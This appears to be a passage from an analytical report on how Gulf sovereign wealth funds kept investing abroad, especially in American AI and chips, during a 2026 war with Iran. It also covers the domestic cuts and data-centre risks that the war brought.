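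G42 has taken the deadline seriously. The Next Web reported in September, citing Bloomberg, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment to secure a Microsoft investment in 2024, and in February 2026 it installed monitoring in its data centres to American specifications.

Qatar received a similar offer on 23 November. The United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, of which 100,000 would go to the state AI company QAI and 200,000 to American companies' data centres in Qatar. In its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce linked the deal to Qatar's $1.2 trillion economic agreement with Trump.

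The Qatari deal gives a rough idea of what dollar-for-dollar matching would cost the UAE. The department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". If that means at least $20 billion for all 300,000 chips, the average price is at least $67,000, and 500,000 chips a year for the UAE would cost at least $33 billion. That is about twice the roughly $17 billion that Abu Dhabi's main funds spent or planned to spend on AI worldwide in a year. The UAE could match the full quota only by investing much more or by counting energy projects and its partners' money.

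### Arms and military protection

The Gulf states depend on the United States even more for defence. They fly American aircraft and fire American interceptors at Iranian missiles, and they cannot quickly switch suppliers during a war. The July rule also made it easier for the Emirati armed forces to buy military equipment. Cook expected the war to bring the Gulf states closer to Washington because of this dependence.

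In September, the Trump administration approved the sale of 48 F-35 fighter jets to Saudi Arabia for an estimated $24.3 billion, subject to a 30-day review by Congress. Saudi Arabia's investment pledge of almost $1 trillion may have helped it buy weapons, but Trump had so far declined the crown prince's reported request to attack the Houthis, who were threatening the kingdom's Red Sea exports. Hancock reported that analysts expected Gulf leaders to ask Trump for firmer security guarantees that month.

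### More independence without moving the money

The war has nevertheless given Gulf governments a reason to rely less on Washington. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that close ties with the United States made the Gulf a target. Iran published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it considered legitimate targets, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia facilities. CSIS expects the Gulf states to seek more strategic autonomy but does not expect them to redirect their technology investment, because they still want to build industries that can outlast oil.

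CSIS recommends Qatar and Kuwait as models because they kept a more independent foreign policy. Their experience in the war does little to support that recommendation. Iran fired less at them than at the UAE, but it still damaged Qatar's gas plant, and both countries lost nearly all their energy exports for months.

The prediction about technology has held up better. The UAE and Qatar have both tied their AI plans more closely to American chips since the war began, and G42 may give up majority Emirati ownership. The Gulf states can act more independently when they buy arms. Saudi Arabia wants to do half of its defence spending at home by 2030 and is working with Chinese and Turkish drone makers, as The Daily Star noted.

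### Whether the threat changed American policy

The best evidence that a threat worked would be a Gulf demand linking investment to a particular American decision, and testimony or documents showing that the demand changed the decision. No such evidence has become public. The adviser's remark about the White House shows at most that officials there were paying attention.

The five biggest-spending Gulf funds invested almost $26 billion between March and May, mostly in developed markets, according to Hancock (2026). There was clearly no general withdrawal, but this cannot settle whether the threat of one gave Gulf governments leverage over Washington, because they would have had no need to carry it out if they got what they wanted.

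American policy on the war is better evidence of whether Gulf investment gave leverage. The April ceasefire came about a month after the reports, but the high oil price gave Trump a more obvious reason to want it. The United States began its blockade within a week of the ceasefire and resumed large-scale strikes in July. If Gulf investors had pressed Trump to end the war, they had achieved little by December.

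The most explicit pressure that American officials described, the Emirati warning about selling oil in yuan, has not led to an announced swap line.

The evidence that Gulf money influenced chip exports is stronger. A US official said in 2025 that the licences followed Emirati investment plans, and the Commerce Department cited Emirati investment when it relaxed the rules in July 2026. In both cases the UAE was offering to invest more, and by July it had also helped the United States in the war.

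## What the funds bought during the war

Gulf sovereign wealth funds kept buying foreign assets throughout the war, although most analysts had expected them to slow down. Global SWF published several running totals during 2026. The totals cover different periods and groups of funds, and some overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Period | Funds counted | Amount | Part of the period in wartime |
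|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Gulf funds including Mubadala, PIF and QIA | almost $25 billion | about a third |
| March to May | PIF, Mubadala, ADIA, QIA and L'imad | almost $26 billion | all |
| January to June | Gulf sovereign funds | $53.9 billion in 108 deals | about two thirds |
| Whole of 2026 (forecast) | Gulf sovereign funds | $136 billion | about ten months |

EnterpriseAM's *War or not, Gulf sovereign funds keep investing* reported the first-quarter total, and Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026) reported the spring total. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reported the half-year total and called it an all-time high. Martin (2026) reported the forecast on 5 October in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*.

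If the first-quarter and half-year totals cover the same funds, those funds invested about $29 billion between April and June. This was more than they invested in the first quarter, most of which passed before the war began. But large deals take months to negotiate, so the funds decided on some of the spring purchases before the war.

In the first six months of 2026, the Gulf funds invested almost as much as state investors from across the Middle East and North Africa did in the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 total was $56.3 billion across 97 deals, according to Arab News' *Gulf funds lead global deals as MENA sovereign assets head to $8.8tn*.

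### The American share

Almost half of the $53.9 billion, or up to $27 billion, went to the United States. *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (Martin, 2026) reported that Gulf funds invested $70 billion there in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. The pace in the first half of 2026 was therefore about a quarter slower than the 2025 average.

PIF's purchase of Electronic Arts explains the difference, accounting for roughly $29 billion of the 2025 total. Without it, the funds invested about $41 billion in the United States that year, or about $20 billion every six months. Compared with that pace, they invested faster in 2026. But some of the largest American deals in the half-year total came before the war, including xAI's January round and the Anthropic round that MGX co-led in February.

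China came second with 17 percent, or about $9 billion. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that PIF agreed to invest $6 billion in Moonton, a Chinese video-game developer. That deal probably made up two thirds of China's total.

### Spending by fund

Global SWF compared each fund's wartime spending with its average over the previous five years. The National reported that four of the five funds had kept up their pace, while QIA was investing about $2 billion less per quarter. The table compares the same wartime spending with an average quarter of 2025, which was a record year.

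| Fund | Developed markets, March–May | Emerging markets, March–May | Total, March–May | Average quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | $2.4 billion | $6.1 billion | $8.5 billion | $9.1 billion ($1.8 billion without Electronic Arts) |
| Mubadala | $5.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $5.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| ADIA | $1.6 billion | $3.3 billion | $4.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| QIA | $3.4 billion | $0.1 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.2 billion |
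| L'imad | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.9 billion (its predecessor ADQ) |

PIF spent the most in the spring. Global SWF said two funds, PIF and ADIA, preferred emerging markets, but in PIF's case this was almost entirely because of the Moonton deal. Excluding that deal, PIF invested about $2.5 billion, nearly all in developed markets. The fund was also planning to concentrate more on the Saudi economy, so its spring total is a poor guide to its later spending abroad.

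ADIA's preference may be broader, but three months is a short time for a $1.1 trillion fund. In April, ADIA also backed the largest buyout of an American medical services company in more than a decade, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf money will back Hollywood's biggest merger*.

Mubadala invested slowly by its own standards early in the war, then sped up. It had invested $15.2 billion by the end of June, more than any other sovereign fund in the world, and $26.2 billion by early October, compared with $17.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. It invested about $11 billion of this in roughly three months, after the June peace memorandum had collapsed. The investments made that summer are the best evidence that the war did not stop Abu Dhabi's funds from investing, because by then Mubadala's managers had known for months that the conflict might be long.

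Mubadala planned to keep investing $39 billion a year, with more of it going to China, South Korea, India and Japan (Rahman, 2026, *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus*). Global SWF counted only about $33 billion for the fund in 2025, probably because it cannot see every investment. The United States accounted for 44 percent of Mubadala's portfolio in August (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*), or about $169 billion if the portfolio was still worth the $385 billion recorded at the end of 2025. Because this share reflects investments made over many years, a shift towards Asia would change it only slowly.

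The war may be only part of the reason for QIA's slowdown. The fund invested $3.5 billion in the spring. If that was $2 billion below its five-year average, the average was about $5.5 billion a quarter. But QIA averaged $4.2 billion a quarter in 2025, and $2.5 billion a quarter in the first nine months of that year. It was therefore already investing less than its long-term average before Iran attacked Ras Laffan, and the loss of gas income gave it a new reason to continue doing so.

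L'imad divided its money almost evenly between developed and emerging markets. In May it announced a $30 billion venture with BlackRock's infrastructure arm and Singapore's Temasek for energy, transport and logistics in the Middle East and Central Asia. The partners will provide some of the money.

### The $82 billion expected in the second half

To reach $136 billion for the year, the funds would have to invest about $82 billion between July and December, about 50% more than in the first six months. Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery could account for nearly a third of that. PIF, L'imad and QIA finalised commitments of just under $24 billion towards the purchase in April, including about $10 billion from PIF, EnterpriseAM reported. The takeover was due to close between July and September if regulators approved it, according to Hancock (2026).

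Global SWF had evidently not counted the $24 billion by the end of May, since PIF's purchases in all developed markets that spring came to only $2.4 billion, far less than its commitment to Paramount. The $24 billion will probably appear in Global SWF's figures for the second half of the year, provided that the takeover closes by December or Global SWF counts the money sooner.

Mubadala could supply much of the rest. If it invests $39 billion over the year, about $24 billion of that will come in the second half. After adding the Paramount money, that leaves $34 billion for Gulf funds' other deals. If Mubadala only repeats its 2025 total of $33 billion, those deals would need to total about $41 billion. The funds other than Mubadala invested $39 billion in the first half, so they would not need to invest much faster to meet the forecast.

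A busy end to the year would not be unusual either. State investors from the whole region had spent only $56.3 billion by the end of September 2025, but seven Gulf funds alone invested at least $119 billion over the full year. More than half of the year's investment therefore came in the last three months, and the Electronic Arts deal accounted for much of that.

The forecast is harder to reconcile with Global SWF's own records. Martin reported that $136 billion would make 2026 the funds' second-busiest year, but the firm had published totals of $119 billion and $126 billion for 2025, a record year. Either Global SWF has since raised its 2025 figure, or the forecast includes more funds than the original seven.

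### AI deals after February

Several Gulf deals during the war involved AI companies or large American financial firms. In most of them, the headline value includes other investors' money or money that had not yet been invested.

| Date | Deal | Headline value | Whose money it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic's funding round | $65 billion | All the investors together; no figure for MGX |
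| July | MGX's first fund | $49 billion | Investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe |
| September | QIA and J.P. Morgan Asset Management | $20 billion | Mostly or entirely QIA's, under a preliminary agreement |
| September | Humain's fundraising for Saudi data centres | $2.5 billion | Saudi and foreign investors, not yet raised |
| November | Anthropic's stock market listing | $93.5 billion | Public investors; no figure for MGX |

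Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's May funding round valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic planned to spend the money on more computing capacity, so the round contributed directly to the AI buildout, but MGX was only one of many investors.

MGX invested through its new fund, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) reports that the fund beat its $45 billion target. Semafor reports that the fund's backers include sovereign funds from the region, but there is no published figure for their share, so some of the money may have come from outside the Gulf.

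By July, MGX's fund had already invested in 14 companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX and the data-centre company Vantage, so the $49 billion was not all new money to spend. The fund also owned part of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so not all of its money went to AI. Capital calls could also spread investors' payments over years.

MGX plans to put up to 80 percent of its whole portfolio into American projects, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Anchored in US AI Ecosystem*. If the new $49 billion fund had the same limit, the United States would receive at most about $39 billion from it, including what MGX had already spent. The fund still matters to American AI companies because it gives MGX a large pool of committed money.

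QIA's partnership with J.P. Morgan has much less to do with AI. The two signed a memorandum of understanding in September, according to Arab News' *Qatar Investment Authority, J.P. Morgan Asset Management plan $20bn partnership* (2026). J.P. Morgan would manage $15 billion of listed shares for QIA in global portfolios, and another $5 billion would finance established medium-sized American companies. QIA could fund the $15 billion by moving shares it already owns from another manager. If J.P. Morgan bought shares on the stock market instead, the companies that issued them would receive no cash from the purchase.

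The Saudi company Humain was seeking $2.5 billion from investors at home and abroad for data centres in the kingdom, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Any foreign investment would bring capital into the Gulf.

Emirati companies outside the main sovereign funds also invested. In 2026, Judan, a new financial group belonging to Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs MGX, bought 50.1 percent of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami investment firm with stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. The purchase gave Judan control of the firm that manages those stakes, but the three companies would receive cash only if Alpha Wave later invested more in them. G42 has invested more directly in American computing. Its subsidiary Core42 runs AI computing clusters in four states, including a new one in Buffalo, New York.

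Gulf money also went to the Americans' main competitors. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported on 26 November that Gulf sovereign funds were increasing their stakes in listed Chinese chip and technology companies and backing Chinese AI start-ups. Xinhua has reason to emphasise such investments, but its report is consistent with Mubadala's plans for Asia.

The most recent total for all of these countries is $29.26 billion, which Gulf sovereign funds invested in technology and digital infrastructure worldwide in the first ten months of 2026, according to Al-Anba's *29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026). American hyperscalers would have spent about $540 billion over the same period if they kept to their plan of $650 billion for the year. The Gulf total would be around 5 percent of that, and the portion that went to American AI must be smaller, because some of the money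 went to China and to technology other than AI.

### How far the UAE had got with its $1.4 trillion

In June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's managing director, visited Washington to promote the first year of the Emirati pledge. He promised to speed up investment in technology and energy infrastructure and met Vice President JD Vance and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Semafor reported. Alongside the visit, the US-UAE Business Council, an association that promotes trade between the two countries, counted more than $100 billion in deals since Trump's May 2025 trip.

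The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* describes this total as investments, purchases and other deals, but does not show how the council calculated it. The accompanying list mixes several kinds of transaction:

- **Aircraft.** Emirates, Etihad and Flydubai ordered Boeing planes for a combined $65.5 billion.
- **Arms.** The United States approved sales worth about $8.6 billion, nearly all of them in March 2026. An approval allows a sale but does not oblige the UAE to buy.
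- **American projects in the UAE.** These include up to $60 billion of oil and gas production and $15.2 billion from Microsoft, which covers spending since 2023.
- **Whole deals with several investors.** The list gives the full $40 billion value of Aligned Data Centers and the full $16 billion raised by the self-driving car company Waymo.
- **Emirati purchases and projects in the United States.** Those with a stated value include a $4 billion aluminium smelter and $2.25 billion for the pipeline owner Traverse Midstream.

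The values on the list add up to about $275 billion, so the council must have left a good deal out of its total. Aircraft, arms and Aligned alone come to $114 billion. The claim could therefore be accurate even if the UAE had invested very little of its own money in the United States.

The listed investments that were clearly made by Emirati investors, are clearly in the United States and have a published price total a little over $6 billion. This understates what the UAE spent, because the list gives no price for MGX's stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Altera, or for the national oil company's share of a Texas gas terminal. But the total also includes the smelter, which is a joint venture with an American company and predates Trump's trip.

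The pledge averages $140 billion a year, twice what all the Gulf sovereign funds together invested in the United States in 2025, their best year.

Progress on energy is easier to measure. The UAE had promised to raise its American energy investments from $70 billion to $440 billion by 2035, about $37 billion a year. A year later the council put them at $85 billion. If both figures count the same things, the UAE added $15 billion, about 40 percent of the yearly average it needed. To reach its target, it would now have to add more than $39 billion a year. XRG, the oil company's investment arm, says it will spend tens of billions on American gas, which could narrow the gap.

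These figures make it hard to accept the ambassador's October statement that the plan was ahead of its first-year targets, unless those targets were low or included purchases. They do not show that the war caused the shortfall. The council counted ten new commercial agreements in early 2026, most of them in March and April, when Iran was still attacking the UAE.

### What deal counts miss

The rise to 108 deals in half a year is good evidence against a general retreat. If Gulf governments had ordered their funds to stop investing abroad, the number of new deals would have fallen within a few months, as long as trackers could detect those deals. The rise is much weaker evidence about how much money left the Gulf, or when.

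The year in which Global SWF counts a deal may not be the year in which the funds committed to it or paid for it. By December 2025, the three Gulf funds had agreed to provide the same $24 billion for the Paramount takeover, according to Fortune (2025). If Global SWF adds that money to the total for late 2026, it will look like wartime investment, although the funds first decided to invest in peacetime. Their choice to go ahead in April partly supports counting it that way. Global SWF included the Electronic Arts purchase in 2025, but the takeover was still pending when the war began, so PIF may have paid for it during the war without adding anything to the 2026 total.

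News reports also blur the difference between promising money and paying it. Semafor wrote that the funds "invested" $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while Zawya's *UAE's Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026* used "committed" for the same sum.

Trackers can also count the same money twice. Suppose Mubadala commits $5 billion to MGX's fund, which then uses the money to buy shares in an AI company. A tracker that records both steps will report $10 billion of Gulf investment, but the AI company will have received $5 billion at most.

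Trackers also value deals differently. S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) counted 150 deals with sovereign backing in 2025, worth $199.9 billion, almost triple the value a year earlier. Global SWF found more than twice as many deals but a lower total of $180.3 billion, up 35 percent, according to EnterpriseAM. S&P counts the full value of each transaction, including the part paid by other buyers, so a few very large takeovers can change its total greatly.

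The most serious gap in these totals is that they leave out what the funds sold. That helps explain how 2025 could be a record year for Gulf deals while little new Gulf money reached the United States. Global SWF noted at the end of 2025 that sales were becoming more important, and that groups including other sovereign funds often bought the assets. When one Gulf fund sells an asset to another, the totals count a purchase even though the asset has only changed hands between Gulf funds.

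The investment figures also omit government bonds. Saudi and Emirati holdings of US Treasuries fell by $13.3 billion in September, about half of what the five funds had invested in the whole spring. Much of that debt probably belonged to central banks rather than the funds, but the money would still have left the United States. This matters less to an AI company, which receives the same cash even if an investor sold Treasuries to raise it.

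The totals also don't show how much the funds would have invested without the war, and even a fund that set a record could have invested less than it intended. Before February, QIA had planned to increase its spending sharply, and Mubadala might have bought more in the spring if Iran had not been attacking the UAE.

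## What was cut and what was brought home

The Gulf funds kept buying abroad during the war, but Saudi Arabia made several well-publicised cuts. Most of these cuts had started, or looked likely, before February 2026. Gulf governments were also putting more money into arms factories, ports and data centres at home, and the data centres could compete with American ones for Gulf capital.

### PIF's foreign share

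PIF's board approved its strategy for 2026 to 2030 on 15 April, less than seven weeks into the war. The fund's governor, Yasir Al Rumayyan, said about 80 percent of its portfolio would be in Saudi Arabia and 20 percent abroad, down from a peak of 30 percent, according to The National (2026). Patterson thought the shift was "more structural" than a response to the war, despite its timing.

The record supports her. Al Rumayyan announced a target of 18 to 20 percent in October 2024, according to Khan (2024), *PIF to cut international portfolio by third in push for domestic investment*. PIF had met that target by the end of 2025, before the war, when its foreign holdings were worth 663 billion riyals ($177 billion) out of about 3.4 trillion, or 19.5 percent, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *كيف توزعت استثمارات PIF السعودي بنهاية 2025؟*. The new target of 20 percent would let PIF hold about $181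 billion of the same portfolio abroad, slightly more than it did before the war.

The domestic target requires a larger change. Saudi assets made up about 76 percent of the portfolio at the end of 2025, and reaching 80 percent would take about another $40 billion, roughly what PIF invested in new Saudi projects in an average year between 2021 and 2025. In August, the fund's finance chief still put the domestic share at around 75 percent in *PIF’s next 5 years* (Alsalman, 2026).

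The 80/20 split may not be a strict rule. PIF (2026) gave no percentages in its April announcement. It described three portfolios: one for developing the Saudi economy, one for its most important companies and one for financial returns in global markets. The fuller version PIF (2026) published in August allowed large investments abroad wherever there was "a compelling case for growth".

A shortage of new money probably limits PIF's foreign investment more than the target does. Callen's AGSI paper *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* found that the fund's assets lost an estimated 4.4 percent in 2025, largely because Saudi shares did badly. The government earlier gave PIF about $320 billion of shares in the oil company Aramco, but such transfers have stopped and the fund increasingly borrows to invest.

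PIF also reduced its US-listed shareholdings before the war, from $27 billion in 62 companies to $13 billion in five during 2025, although Callen notes that it may have moved some of the shares to companies it owns. Even if PIF sold only half of the $14 billion difference, it raised more than the cuts it announced in 2026 would save in several years.

PIF did complete its largest foreign purchase during the war. In August it and its partners, the investment firms Silver Lake and Affinity Partners, took over Electronic Arts for about $55 billion, according to Arab News' *PIF-led consortium completes $55bn Electronic Arts acquisition* (2026). PIF had signed that deal in 2025, and it would have been much harder to leave than the promises that Saudi Arabia dropped.

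### The Metropolitan Opera and LIV Golf

Saudi Arabia would have paid New York's Metropolitan Opera up to $200 million over eight years to perform near Riyadh for three weeks each winter, though news reports often described the money as a gift. In April 2026 the Met announced that its "planned agreement" with the Saudi culture ministry was off because of the kingdom's economic situation, according to The New Arab's *Met Opera says Saudi partnership has fallen through*. Peter Gelb, the Met's general manager, said Saudi officials had blamed the war and the disruption to oil shipments, according to BroadwayWorld's *Met Opera's $200 Million Saudi Arabia Deal Falls Through*.

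The deal was already in trouble in January. The Art Newspaper (2026) reported that month that the payout seemed to be late, and quoted Gelb as saying that the Saudis had had to "recalibrate". He was worried enough to lay off staff, cut top executives' pay and postpone a new production (Salazar, *Metropolitan Opera Announces Layoffs, Salary Cuts & Postponement of a New Production*).

The war probably turned a delay into a cancellation. Saudi Arabia hardly needed the money, since $25 million a year is about 0.06 percent of the $44 billion deficit it had budgeted for 2026. The loss was far more serious for the Met, which faced a $30 million shortfall by the end of its financial year.

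LIV Golf, a professional league that PIF had financed since 2022, cost much more. On 30 April PIF said it would stop funding the league after the 2026 season because it no longer fitted PIF's investment strategy. DW reported that PIF also cited "current macro dynamics", a phrase that could include the war. PIF had spent more than $5 billion on LIV, or about $1 billion for each of its five seasons, according to CBS News' *LIV Golf shutting down after debtors bail and players head for exits*.

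LIV filed for bankruptcy on 8 September. The investment firm BC Partners offered $300 million for a cheaper version of the league, but the rescue failed and LIV announced its closure on 5 November. The National's *LIV Golf faces liquidation as $300m rescue deal collapses* (2026) reported that BC Partners pulled out after PIF withdrew its backing. CBS News gave more weight to the fact that stars such as Jon Rahm did not want to take part. LIV would have been an obvious candidate for closure even in peacetime once PIF began to put returns ahead of growth, though the war may have brought the decision forward.

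### Cuts inside Saudi Arabia

Several of PIF's domestic projects also shrank, which suggests that it was not simply moving money home. Martin's *Saudi set to drop plans for five 2034 World Cup stadiums* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia was preparing to drop five of the 15 football stadiums it had planned for the tournament. El Plural's *La era del cheque en blanco saudí empieza a agotarse* (2026) describes new controls on football and a slowdown at the stadium in Neom, the kingdom's $500 billion desert development. The Spanish newspaper concluded that Saudi Arabia was still investing in sport but had begun to demand a return.

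Al Rumayyan insisted in April that PIF had cancelled nothing at Neom. He also said that The Line, a 170-kilometre city for about 9 million people, did not have to exist by 2030. *Vision 2030 under pressure* (2026), by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, traces such changes to a review of Vision 2030 just before the war, in which the government decided to discontinue several unrealistic projects and prioritise sectors such as AI and tourism.

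The war directly caused some cancellations in October. Al-Monitor's *From Six Kings Slam to FIFAe finals, Saudi Arabia's events derailed* (2026) reports that organisers called off or postponed flagship events in Saudi Arabia after deadly Houthi attacks. These included the Six Kings Slam, a tennis tournament, and the FIFAe finals, a video-game football competition. The immediate reason was safety, and the cancellations do not show that the kingdom could no longer afford the events.

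| Cut | Size | Signs before the war | Likely role of the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF's foreign share | From a peak of 30 percent to 20 percent | Share already about 20 percent | Little or none |
| Metropolitan Opera | Up to $200 million over eight years | Payment apparently late | Probably turned a delay into a cancellation |
| LIV Golf | About $1 billion a season | PIF already rethinking its priorities | May have brought the decision forward |
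| World Cup stadiums | Five of 15 | Government already dropping other projects | Added to existing budget pressure |
| October events | No published figure | None known | Direct cause |

All of these cuts were Saudi, which fits the kingdom's shortage of money before the war. None of them affected the larger promises Reuters listed in March, such as the UAE's $50 billion for Canada or the Qatari-backed project in Egypt.

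### Defence, ports and railways

Gulf governments pay for their missiles and aircraft mainly from their budgets, while the sovereign funds build up companies that make or repair military equipment. PIF founded Saudi Arabian Military Industries (SAMI) in 2017, and SAMI owns 51 percent of a joint venture with the American arms maker Lockheed Martin. Under a 2024 agreement with Raytheon, another American company, SAMI is to assemble and test parts of the Patriot missile defence system, according to Mason's *The Power of Capital*.

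The UAE's main arms company, EDGE, was founded in 2019 and absorbed a defence group that was 60 percent owned by Mubadala, which still invests in aircraft manufacturing and maintenance. Both countries therefore had their defence companies well before Iran's attacks. The war has given them a strong reason to expand these companies, but there is no published total for what the funds have added since February. That spending could benefit American arms makers but would do little for American AI companies.

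The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had a clearer effect on transport plans. L'imad is planning to invest billions of dollars in port infrastructure outside the strait, according to AGSI. L'imad owns most of what it needs to move goods across the country, including the port operator AD Ports, the national railway company Etihad Rail and the delivery company Aramex. A factory near Abu Dhabi could send containers by rail or road to the UAE's east coast, where ships could collect them without entering the Gulf.

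In August L'imad offered to buy out AD Ports' other shareholders at a price that valued the company at $8.66 billion. The buyout would pay those shareholders, not fund construction, but full control would make it easier for L'imad to finance projects that take years to earn a profit. Other companies are already changing their routes. In September Emirates Global Aluminium signed an agreement with the port operator Gulftainer to export more metal from the east coast.

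Saudi planners likewise promoted Neom's port, on the northern Red Sea, as a transport hub. This may help explain why Al Rumayyan called Oxagon, Neom's planned industrial zone, a "must" while giving The Line more time. Ships from Europe can reach Neom through the Suez Canal without passing the Houthis at Bab al-Mandab, though ships from Asia would normally have to pass them.

New routes make a country less dependent on the strait, but its trade remains within Iran's reach. The tanker hit by a projectile in early December was anchored off Khor Fakkan, on the same east coast.

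ADIA, Abu Dhabi's largest fund, is poorly suited to running ports or arms factories. It has almost no domestic holdings, so it would need a new mandate and probably new staff. It could help more quickly by selling foreign assets or handing over income, and letting the government or L'imad spend the money.

### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March, according to Fattah and colleagues, though the number is only two in some accounts. In July Iran said it had fired missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to two of them. In early September Amazon was still advising customers to avoid the affected parts of its network.

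Iran also threatened the Gulf's most important AI project, the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Revolutionary Guard published satellite footage of the site and named it a potential target, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*.

Analysts disagreed about how much the attacks would slow construction. Soliman (2026) argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran had failed to scare investors away. The Gulf still had cheap energy, patient state capital and a good location for serving users in South Asia and East Africa, and air defences had stopped about 95 percent of Iran's missiles and drones by early May. But by Soliman's figures 403 still got through, about six a day, which makes the interception rate less reassuring for the owner of a data centre worth billions of dollars.

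Private companies were more cautious than governments. The Next Web reported in the spring that the developer Pure Data Center Group had paused investment decisions in the Middle East, and a lawyer in the field said decisions were taking longer. An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones preferred to wait. A security company that sells protective walls and similar measures said they could add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a site.

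### The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain

Work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued through the war, with extra protection for workers at the war's peak. In September the developer, Khazna, still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. That is a fifth of the gigawatt planned for OpenAI and 4 percent of the whole campus. OpenAI said it was making good progress in the UAE, but it had pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi was reportedly no longer called Stargate.

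Saudi Arabia's Humain is at an earlier stage, with plans for more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, including 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. At a Saudi technology conference that the war had delayed by four months, it agreed to build a 250-megawatt data centre with the American cloud company Together AI (Hancock 2026, *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15bn tech deals at LEAP*). Amazon and Humain also aim to provide up to 50 megawatts by 2028. The two projects would supply about 16 percent of Humain's 2030 target. xAI announced its own Saudi data centre, which would start at 50 megawatts and could grow to 500.

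These deals suggest that American companies had not given up on the Gulf, but most of the agreements are for future construction. Winston Ma, a law professor and AI investor, warned that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, the Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

### Whether Gulf campuses take money from American ones

Soliman puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion. Abu Dhabi's main funds have recently spent, or plan to spend, about $17 billion a year on AI worldwide, so the emirate's first gigawatt would cost as much as two to three years of that spending. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts, which would cost $240 billion to $500 billion. Even the lower figure is twice the total that seven large Gulf funds invested in 2025.

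The funds will not have to pay all of this themselves. Construction will take years, lenders can cover much of the cost, and some tenants will bring their own chips. Humain is already looking to raise $2.5 billion in outside money. That would build only 50 to 80 megawatts without borrowing, but roughly 170 to 280 megawatts if lenders supplied 70 percent of the cost.

Foreign investors' caution could increase competition for Gulf money. Soliman notes that the Gulf states already provide the capital under many of the agreements, which reduces the risk for American hyperscalers. If private investors stay away or demand higher returns because of the war, the Gulf funds will have to supply more of the money or accept slower construction. Some partners have stayed, including the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, which confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with QIA would go ahead.

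The campuses also support American AI companies. They use chips bought from Nvidia and can provide OpenAI or Together AI with computing capacity that those companies would otherwise have to finance elsewhere. The UAE has also promised to match its data centres with American ones, so building at home could increase what it has to finance in the United States.

American data-centre builders such as Crusoe have more to lose. A Gulf campus can replace some of the computing that OpenAI would have rented in Texas, but a company that wanted to build in Texas earns nothing from it. Chips are also scarce, so a large shipment to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could delay deliveries to an American site.
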